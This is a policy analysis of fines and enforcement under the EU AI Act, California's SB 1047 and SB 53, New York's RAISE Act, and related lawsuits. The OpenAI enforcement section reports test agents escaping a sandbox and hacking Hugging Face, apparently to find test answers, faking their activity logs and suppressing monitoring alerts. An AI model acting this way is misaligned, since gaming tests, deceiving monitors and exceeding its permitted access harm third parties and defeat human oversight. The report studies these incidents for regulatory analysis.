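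The AI Office also has few people to examine models from dozens of providers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff members just days before enforcement began. That is more than the ten positions California funded for SB 53, and the Commission can also hire outside experts. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had enough legal power but needed more political backing, money and technical expertise.

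### The research exemption

The companies' strongest defence is that the Act may not cover what happened. The definition of a general-purpose model in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both provisions seem to apply if a model escapes while its developer is still testing it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He found no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

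The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to Bloomberg's sources, the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A practical argument also supports this reading, since the Act requires a provider to have assessed a model's risks by the day of release, and it can hardly do so without starting during development.

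A lab that tests a model it already sells cannot easily claim that the model is not yet on the market, as the Article 2(8) exemption requires. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached other companies' computers, but the Act's definition covers only deliberate testing outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these models to get out.

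OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Code to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents, and Pandit suggests that regulators check whether they kept those promises. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes. The Commission can consider the promises when it sets a fine only if it has first established an offence.

If the narrow reading prevails, the Act will govern which models a lab may sell in Europe but not how it develops them. A lab could train a model of any size, use it internally to speed up its own research, and have no obligations to the EU for that model until it decided to release it. California would still require a summary of the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use.

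## Fines tied to computing cost in SB 1047 and early RAISE drafts

Legislators in California and New York first proposed much larger fines than the flat caps in the low millions of dollars that they eventually enacted, and some of those fines would have grown with the cost of training a model. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act set these limits at 5% and 15%. The percentage-based fines were the most likely of any the two states considered to make a lab hesitate over a bigger training run.

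### Which violations triggered SB 1047's fine

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have let the Attorney General seek the percentage fine only for a violation that killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A lab that merely published its safety plan late would not have faced the fine, although the Attorney General could still have asked for a court order. Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the fine in August 2024 after Anthropic and others objected to penalties before any harm had occurred.

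Even after a model caused harm, the lab would have owed a fine only if it had broken one of its duties, chiefly the duty to take reasonable care that its model did not cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. To decide whether a lab had taken reasonable care, a court would have looked at how good its safety protocol was, whether staff followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models.

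The fine was a share of the cost of the computing used to train the model, priced at the average market rate for cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the lab had paid. Google, which trains on its own chips, would have been fined as if it had rented them, and a lab that had paid extra for scarce capacity would have been fined on less than it spent. The calculation left out salaries and, on the most natural reading, failed runs and small-scale experiments.

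SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at cloud prices, so the maximum fine for a first violation was at least $10 million for a model trained from scratch. The bill also covered fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, so the maximum for a company that adapted someone else's model could have started at $1 million if a court had counted only the fine-tuning.

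### How the caps shrank

The first version of New York's bill, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), appeared in March 2025. Its percentages were half of California's, but it was harsher in two ways. The fine applied to any breach of the act's transparency section, including a late incident report that harmed nobody, and it was based on the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, not just the one involved. A lab with five models that each cost $1 billion in computing could have owed $250 million for one late report. SB 1047 would have imposed no percentage fine for the same lapse, and at most $100 million for a first violation that did cause harm.

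Under this draft, a lab that committed eight violations, seven of which a court treated as subsequent, could have owed 5% for the first and 15% for each of the others, a total of 110% of what it had spent on computing to train its frontier models. Rinehart put the draft's fines at $5 million to $15 million, but those figures hold only for a developer whose training costs totalled $100 million, the lowest amount the draft covered.

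By the time the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, flat caps of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. Those sums equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, so New York in effect applied SB 1047's fine for the cheapest covered model to every model its own bill covered. A flat cap avoids disputes over what a training run cost, whereas the March draft relied on cost figures that developers reported to the state themselves. The New York State Senate's text of the passed bill also dropped the yearly cost report.

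The March 2026 rewrite cut the caps by another 90%, which Morrison Foerster describes as a move towards California's $1 million cap. But the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, lists the $3 million cap for repeat violations as an increase over California's law in his New York State Senate announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which also describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". Neither account explains why $1 million is enough to deter a large lab. The law firm Burgher Gray writes in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that the resulting penalty structure "satisfies no one".

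SB 53's cap also fell, from $10 million to $1 million, but that description hides a change in the other direction. The July 2025 amendments, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out, divided violations into tiers:

- **Up to $10,000** for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A developer had 30 days to correct its first such violation without paying anything.
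- **Up to $100,000** for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both.
- **Up to $1 million, then $10 million for repeats**, for a knowing violation that created a material risk.

The final law has a single cap of $1 million and no grace period. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for the worst repeat offence, but rose from $10,000 to $1 million for an innocent late filing. Courts must still consider severity, so a trivial lapse should bring a small fine. But according to the Assembly's September 2025 floor analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called $1 million "excessive" for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The analysis lists the cut from $10 million but gives no reason for it.

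The table shows the maximum fines under each version for a lab with one frontier model. Each cell gives the maximum for a first violation, then for a later one.

| Version | Rule | $100 million run | $1 billion run | $5 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | 10%, then 30% | $10 million, $30 million | $100 million, $300 million | $500 million, $1.5 billion |
| RAISE draft, March 2025 | 5%, then 15% | $5 million, $15 million | $50 million, $150 million | $250 million, $750 million |
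| SB 53 draft, July 2025 (worst tier) | Flat | $1 million, $10 million | $1 million, $10 million | $1 million, $10 million |
| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Flat | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million | $10 million, $30 million |
| SB 53, in force | Flat | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $1 million |
| RAISE, as amended in March 2026 | Flat | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

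For a $100 million training run, New York's flat caps of June 2025 match SB 1047's maximum fines. For a $5 billion run, SB 1047's maximum for a first violation is 50 times the June 2025 cap and 500 times the cap in force today. A $1 million fine is 1% of the cost of the $100 million run and 0.02% of the cost of the $5 billion run.

The resulting fines are still small compared with a leading lab's total budget. The $100 million maximum for a $1 billion run is slightly less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day of the third quarter of 2026, and $500 million is less than five days' worth. Only the 30% rate on a very large run produces a fine, $1.5 billion, as large as the EU's maximum for Anthropic based on its projected 2026 revenue.

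### Why a percentage acts as a charge on scale

Suppose a lab thinks it has a probability q of paying a fine on its next model, and the fine is a fraction r of the computing cost. The expected fine works like the charge t in the earlier example of a $5 billion and a $10 billion programme, with t equal to q × r. A flat cap does not affect that comparison, just as the fixed cost did not.

The charge depends mostly on q. If, for illustration, a lab puts the chance of a 10% fine at one in twenty, the charge is 0.5%, far below the 20% at which the lab in that example switched to the smaller programme. A single 10% fine cannot reach that level even if the lab is certain to pay it. A 30% fine can, but only if the lab believes it has at least a two-thirds chance of paying.

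A flat cap also weighs slightly more on larger programmes if larger models are more likely to cause harm. If the chance of a fine is 1% for the smaller programme and 4% for the larger one, the expected penalties under a 10% fine are $5 million and $40 million, which reduces the larger programme's $1 billion lead by $35 million. Under a $1 million cap, the expected penalties are $10,000 and $40,000, and no lab would notice the $30,000 difference.

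These calculations overstate the fine because they treat the whole programme's cost as the cost of training one model. A lab could also reduce the base, the computing cost used to set the fine, without shrinking its budget, by spending less on the training run and more on experiments, generating training data or running models to answer queries. By Epoch AI's estimate, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 already fell outside such a base.

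### Complying and scaling anyway

The fine adds to a lab's expected costs only if the lab expects to break the law. Suppose that complying with SB 1047 would have cost $20 million a year. This assumed figure is well above the estimates for SB 53 because SB 1047 also required audits and a shutdown capability. A lab that complies pays no fine, so if compliance costs the same for both programmes, the larger one keeps its full $1 billion lead.

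Even a careful lab could not have reduced q, its chance of being fined, to zero. Courts apply the "reasonable care" standard after something has gone wrong, and a lab cannot be sure in advance that its precautions will look adequate. But if the remaining chance of a 10% fine were 1%, the expected fine would be 0.1% of computing cost, or $10 million on a $10 billion programme. The fine alone would probably not hold back a training run unless the lab were unusually pessimistic or the law very vague.

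Fines set as a percentage of computing cost would have given labs a reason to spend more on avoiding violations. Under SB 1047, a precaution that lowered the chance of a first violation by one percentage point would have been worth up to $5 million to a lab whose model cost $5 billion in computing to train. Under a $1 million cap, the same precaution is worth up to $10,000, less than the cost of a few days of a senior researcher's time. The incentive under SB 1047 would also have grown as models became more expensive, while under a flat cap it stays the same.

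That was close to the sponsors' stated aim in New York. Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom Rinehart quotes, wrote that the act would ensure that "no company has an economic incentive to cut corners". A $1 million cap removes that incentive only if cutting corners saves very little or the company fears something other than the fine.

### The veto, and the claim that SB 1047 would drive labs away

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not give the size of the fines as a reason for the veto, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing, so it could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of large ones. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

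His objection to the threshold also applies to the fine, although he did not make that point. The maximum fine for a cheap model that helped cause a massacre would have been smaller than for an expensive one that damaged a warehouse. SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by letting the Attorney General also seek damages, including punitive damages, which would have depended on the harm and the lab's conduct rather than the training budget. After a catastrophe, the damages could easily have been larger than the fine.

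Many in Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, including OpenAI, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, and that Congress should regulate the subject instead. Other critics warned that requiring a shutdown switch would end the free release of model weights, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The Future of Privacy Forum counts the shutdown switch and the fines tied to computing cost among the bill's most controversial provisions.

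Wiener replied that leaving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. He also called it a "commonsense measure" that turned promises the large companies had already made into law, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The final text supports the sponsors on the shutdown switch, since the requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, thought critics would never get a lighter bill that still did anything useful, but SB 53 was much lighter a year later.

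Wiener's answer about relocation is convincing for labs that want Californian customers, but it does not address the claim that development would slow down everywhere. For the reasons above, the fines give that claim little support. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm makes it more plausible. The ban also covered most internal use, so a lab could not simply have kept such a model for its own work.

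Suppose a lab has spent $5 billion on training and sees a 5% chance that the ban will apply. If it could recover nothing from a banned model, its expected loss would be $250 million, ten times the expected cost of a 5% chance of a first-violation fine. Like the fine, the loss would grow with the size of the run. In practice, a lab could often have added safeguards and released the model later, losing only the revenue it would have earned during the delay.

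## OpenAI and enforcement in California

California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force in 2026, so only California's record can show how likely a state is to fine a lab for breaking such a law. By early December, the state had announced no fine or lawsuit under SB 53. In those eleven months, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating the law, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and California sued OpenAI under much older statutes.

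### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated at launch as High for cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model qualified for the rating. But the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company applied the rating as a precaution.

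Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on a model with a High cybersecurity rating, to stop the model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI could have violated the law by skipping a safeguard it had chosen for itself.

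OpenAI had other protections. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked heavy users of the hacking functions to verify their identity. Those measures protect against people who misuse the model, but the dispute was about a model that misbehaves on its own.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards apply only to a model that has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and the views of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was perfectly clear. The Midas Project said that a weaker OpenAI model already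 led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security firm Irregular tested it on a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks, it solved none. To win, the Attorney General would have to prove that the framework's condition was clear and, if OpenAI's reading prevailed, that the model had an ability nobody can measure directly.

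The possible fine was small for OpenAI. One missing set of safeguards for one model most naturally counts as one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. OpenAI earned that much in about 40 minutes at its 2025 rate. A misleading statement about compliance could have added another $1 million. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

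### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The company keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Having two policies makes a complaint like the one in February harder to bring, because a lab that skips a safeguard promised only in its voluntary policy has not clearly broken the binding one.

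The new framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes tiers of danger from one to three. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of at least three violations of the new framework.

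OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

The newer document's wording gives OpenAI several defences. The company promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It set out no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. For cyber offence, the gap may only be in the labels. Tier 2's description closely matches OpenAI's definition of a High cybersecurity rating, so a reader who knows the rating can more or less infer the tier.

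The complaint is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI states without qualification in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it did not follow its framework. If it made one and published nothing, it probably broke SB 53's separate requirement to summarise catastrophic risk assessments in each transparency report.

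Three models would mean three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million. If a court counted each of the four categories separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million, about eight hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced no action on either allegation. The two disputes also show how a lab can lower its chance of a fine. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, so a lab can freely add phrases like "where appropriate" that make a violation much harder to prove.

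### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find the test answers there. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part.

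At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is mostly because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The hack injured nobody, and nobody has suggested that it caused catastrophic losses.

The remaining route to enforcement was the duty to report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke deception, although KQED describes it as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have had to show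 that agents trying to cheat on a test had materially raised the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Snow's answer is defensible, though a stricter regulator might have given a different one.

The law also didn't cover similar incidents, including those in which agents at Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

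SB 53 imposes duties besides reporting, and the hack might have breached one of them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists running models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections as a security measure. Failing to do so could count as a breach of the framework. But the framework's risk assessments cover only released models and, in some cases, internal use, and one of the models involved was unreleased. OpenAI could argue that its binding promises did not cover the test.

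Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but his claim is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement. SB 1047 counted a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. To fine OpenAI, the state would also have had to prove that the company broke one of its duties and that the breach caused one of the harms listed in the bill, such as damage to property.

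### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Its proposed definition seems to describe the Hugging Face hack quite closely. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

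OpenAI wrote that tighter security for testing and training had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It had also paused some internal work on Astra until stronger controls were ready, though no law required the pause. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the added security cost. If it was even 1% of the cost of a frontier training run, it came to $10 million to $30 million, several times the $3 million maximum fine for the three models in the September complaint. The hack and OpenAI's fear of another one slowed its research more than an SB 53 fine plausibly could.

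A legal duty to monitor models in training would also differ from the duties in SB 53 because its cost would probably grow with the amount of computing monitored. If monitoring took 2% of a lab's computing, it would have the same effect as the charge t in the earlier example, and a lab whose returns rise with the logarithm of computing would shrink its programme by about 2%. The effect would be smaller for a lab that monitors its models anyway, as OpenAI had begun to do.

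Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established labs, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring tools. He also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI made the same argument in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but early-stage companies often could not. In 2026 it would presumably answer that SB 53's revenue threshold spares most of those companies. The legislature had not adopted the proposal by December.

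### The lawsuit of 16 November

Within weeks of the hack, fifteen state attorneys general gave OpenAI formal notice to preserve every record of the breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. A multistate letter of 4 August that carries the details of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) faults OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated.

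Bonta announced his own investigation in early September. He said he was also watching whether the industry complied with consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). That list does not include SB 53. He also had leverage beyond what state law gave him, because OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with his office in 2025, as a condition of its restructuring, that included safety and security commitments. At the end of September he served a subpoena on the company as part of what the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as a formal investigation.

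California's attorney general sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and misled its customers and the public about its precautions. He wrote that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but that it had refused to describe all the incidents and had answered the subpoenas mostly with public material.

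OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major lab had identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. OpenAI gave the investigators behind the main independent report access to only an 18-day period, and they agreed not to assess whether its safeguards had worked, according to Mission Local.

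The complaint does not cite SB 53 in its caption or opening paragraphs. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Press accounts of the suit do not report a claim for SB 53's penalty. Prosecutors could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on a violation of almost any other statute. They could argue that OpenAI broke its SB 53 framework and seek the Unfair Competition Law's penalties for it.

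OpenAI may use SB 53 as a defence. California's Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech* (1999) that a court cannot condemn a practice as unfair if the legislature has specifically permitted it. OpenAI could argue that legislators decided in SB 53 which AI incidents matter and left this one out. The argument looks weak because *Cel-Tech* requires clear permission, and a law does not permit a hack just because it does not require a report on it.

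### What $2,500 per violation can add up to

The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It does not define what counts as one violation, and courts choose a unit that fits the facts. The table applies the maximum to several units a court might consider. The numbers of incidents, agents and actions come from the complaint and press reports, and the number of customers is an assumption.

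| Unit counted as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control incident admitted by OpenAI | 80 | $200,000 |
| Day, over one year | 365 | $0.9 million |
| Agent that joined the hack | 700 | $1.8 million |
| Automated action during the hack | 17,000 | $42.5 million |
| California customer whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The size of the fine depends mostly on whether the case is about the hack or about what OpenAI told people. The hack directly harmed one company, and counting violations by incident or by agent produces fines no larger than SB 53's. Counting each automated action as a separate violation would be a stretch, because the actions were steps in a single attack. Only the deception claim could lead to large fines, because OpenAI has many customers in California.

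In the Johnson & Johnson case, courts counted each deceptive communication as a violation. In a false-advertising case against the online retailer Overstock, they counted days, and the company paid about $6.8 million. The state must also prove what the company communicated. The appeals court cut about $42 million from the original Johnson & Johnson award because prosecutors had no good evidence of what sales staff had told doctors in person. Most of OpenAI's safety promises appear in blog posts and system cards, which few ChatGPT customers read, so a court is unlikely to count every customer as a violation. It is also unlikely to impose the full $2,500 per customer, because the total penalty must be proportionate.

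If the state wins, a more realistic award might be in the tens of millions of dollars, judging by the cases above. An award of $50 million would equal about a day and a half of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but it would be 50 times the SB 53 maximum for a single violation.

Other states have higher penalties per violation. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, under state consumer protection law and several other legal theories, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Boone reports that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by November. Those cases concern harm to users, so counting violations by customer is much easier than it would be in a case about a hack.

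### Orders, profits and nuisance

The fines may be the least important part of California's suit. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the request as monetary damages, but the Attorney General cannot recover ordinary damages under the Unfair Competition Law. He can seek penalties, refunds and, since 2024, a defendant's gains from the unlawful conduct. Those gains would be hard to calculate because OpenAI does not sell its internal tests, so the state would have to trace part of a finished model's revenue to the unsafe way the company developed it.

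The nuisance claim has no cap on cost. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, and the remedy is abatement, meaning the defendant pays to remove the hazard. In California's long case against lead paint makers, a trial court ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to clean up homes. An appeals court narrowed the order, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case depended on whether the companies had promoted paint they knew to be dangerous, which may be why Bonta stresses that OpenAI knew the risks of its models.

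Nuisance claims against companies often fail, however. In 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a case in which several local governments sought up to $50 billion from opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can argue that a few escapes from tests are not a continuing condition like lead paint on a wall. Bonta's best answer is his figure of more than 80 incidents. OpenAI can also argue that it has already strengthened its safeguards. Bonta can respond by citing the company's disclosure in early October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

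An order about testing would affect a lab's plans more directly than a fine. Suppose a judge required an outside expert to approve the test environment for each new model, and the approval delayed a release by 30 days. If the delay cut OpenAI's revenue by a tenth, as in the earlier illustration for Anthropic, the company would lose about $107 million at its 2025 revenue rate, or 35 times the maximum fine for the three violations alleged in September. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, so it could not be the basis for such an order. The European Commission, which is examining the same escapes, could also impose restrictions.

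### The chance of an SB 53 fine

The public record contains four alleged SB 53 violations, one from February and three from September, and no announced enforcement. This is weak evidence that enforcement is unlikely. If each allegation had an independent 53% chance of leading to public action by now, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no public action on any of the four. The allegations are also not independent, since they concern one company and one prosecutor, and nobody has proved that any of them was a violation.

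The state's silence also means little, because enforcement takes time and the Attorney General does not comment on open investigations. California's consumer privacy law became enforceable in July 2020, but Bonta did not announce the first public settlement under it, $1.2 million from the retailer Sephora, until August 2022. Funding for eight SB 53 positions in his department became available only in the 2026–27 budget year.

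Bonta's choice of law in the OpenAI case is more informative. His case concerned broken safety policies and misleading assurances, which are close to what SB 53 forbids, and he had a subpoena to gather evidence, yet he sued under general statutes. He may add SB 53 later, or he may have concluded that OpenAI's framework did not cover the test. Practical advantages alone could also explain the choice, since under the general statutes he can seek court orders, OpenAI's profits and, by some methods of counting, much larger penalties for the same work.

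A rough estimate assumes that the Attorney General seriously investigates 40% to 60% of credible public allegations, pursues 20% to 50% of those under SB 53 rather than dropping them or using another law, and wins or settles 70% of the cases he brings. The chance that such an allegation leads to an SB 53 fine is then about 6% to 21%. These assumptions fit the record, but the record cannot confirm them. The chance is far lower for violations that nobody outside the lab notices, because the state has no auditors and the reporting rule missed the largest known incident. Bonta learned of the more than 80 losses of control from OpenAI, after his office began asking questions.

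A frontier lab in California therefore seems to have more to fear from general law than from SB 53. The two are connected because SB 53 requires large labs to publish their safety promises, which a prosecutor can compare with what the lab did. A lab that breaks a promise risks a penalty of up to $1 million under SB 53, as well as a deception claim under the Unfair Competition Law, whose penalties have no overall cap.

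## Anthropic's copyright settlement

Laws that aren't specific to AI have already cost one frontier lab far more than any state transparency fine is likely to. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. That is 1,500 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, and about as much as the largest EU fine Anthropic could face, based on its projected 2026 revenue. The company's later actions provide some evidence of whether a payment that large changes a lab's plans.

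### The claim and what it could have cost

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had copied about seven million pirated books from two websites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on books and scanning printed books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, which does not require the copyright owner's permission. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library of pirated copies, and left that claim for trial.

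US copyright law lets a court award damages for each work without proof that the owner lost money. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the range as $200 to $150,000 per work and the number of works as 482,460. Anthropic's possible liability therefore ranged from $96 million to $72 billion. It settled for about $3,100 per work, 2% of the maximum.

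The exposure was this large because of the number of violations, n in the earlier formula. The maximum damages for one book are less than a sixth of SB 53's $1 million cap per violation. But a lab might commit a handful of SB 53 violations in a year, while the case against Anthropic covered nearly half a million books.

The court approved the settlement partly because the authors could have lost at trial or on appeal. Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a class. A multi-billion-dollar verdict would also have been at risk, since courts have questioned whether due process allows statutory damages that large.

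### Payments and other terms

Anthropic is paying in four instalments, according to AI Law Wiki: $300 million by 2 October 2025, $300 million after final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million by 25 September 2027. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Anthropic made the third payment on 19 August, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, bringing the total paid to $1.05 billion. In early September, the last $450 million, plus interest, was still outstanding, and Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) projected a first distribution to authors and publishers of about $2,204 per work by 15 November.

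Three law firms have appealed for a share of the lawyers' fees, and a class member who wanted a larger payout has also appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The fee appeals do not affect what Anthropic owes, because the fees come out of the settlement fund. The authors' lawyers will receive $101.6 million, about a hundred times the maximum SB 53 fine for one violation.

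Besides paying, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, except those the law requires it to preserve, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic stated that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Some class members asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models, license books or credit its sources, but the court held that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic therefore didn't have to withdraw, retrain or delay any model.

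The settlement ends only the claims over copying before 25 August 2025. It does not license Anthropic to use the books in future, and authors can still sue over what the models produce. The owners of 1,802 works opted out, and Writer Beware reports that a group of 100 of these authors and publishers have filed their own lawsuits. If all 1,802 works won the maximum, Anthropic would owe another $270 million.

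### The payment in 2025 and in 2026

The $1.5 billion settlement was more than Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter of 2025, when it signed. A year later, Anthropic was bringing in that much revenue about every eight days.

| Measure | 2025 | Settlement as a share | 2026 | Settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $1.382 billion | 109% | $16.956 billion | 9% |
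| Full-year revenue | $4.6 billion | 33% | About $50 billion (projected) | 3% |
| Funding round | $13 billion (September) | 12% | $65 billion (May) | 2% |
| Valuation at that round | $183 billion | 0.8% | $965 billion | 0.16% |

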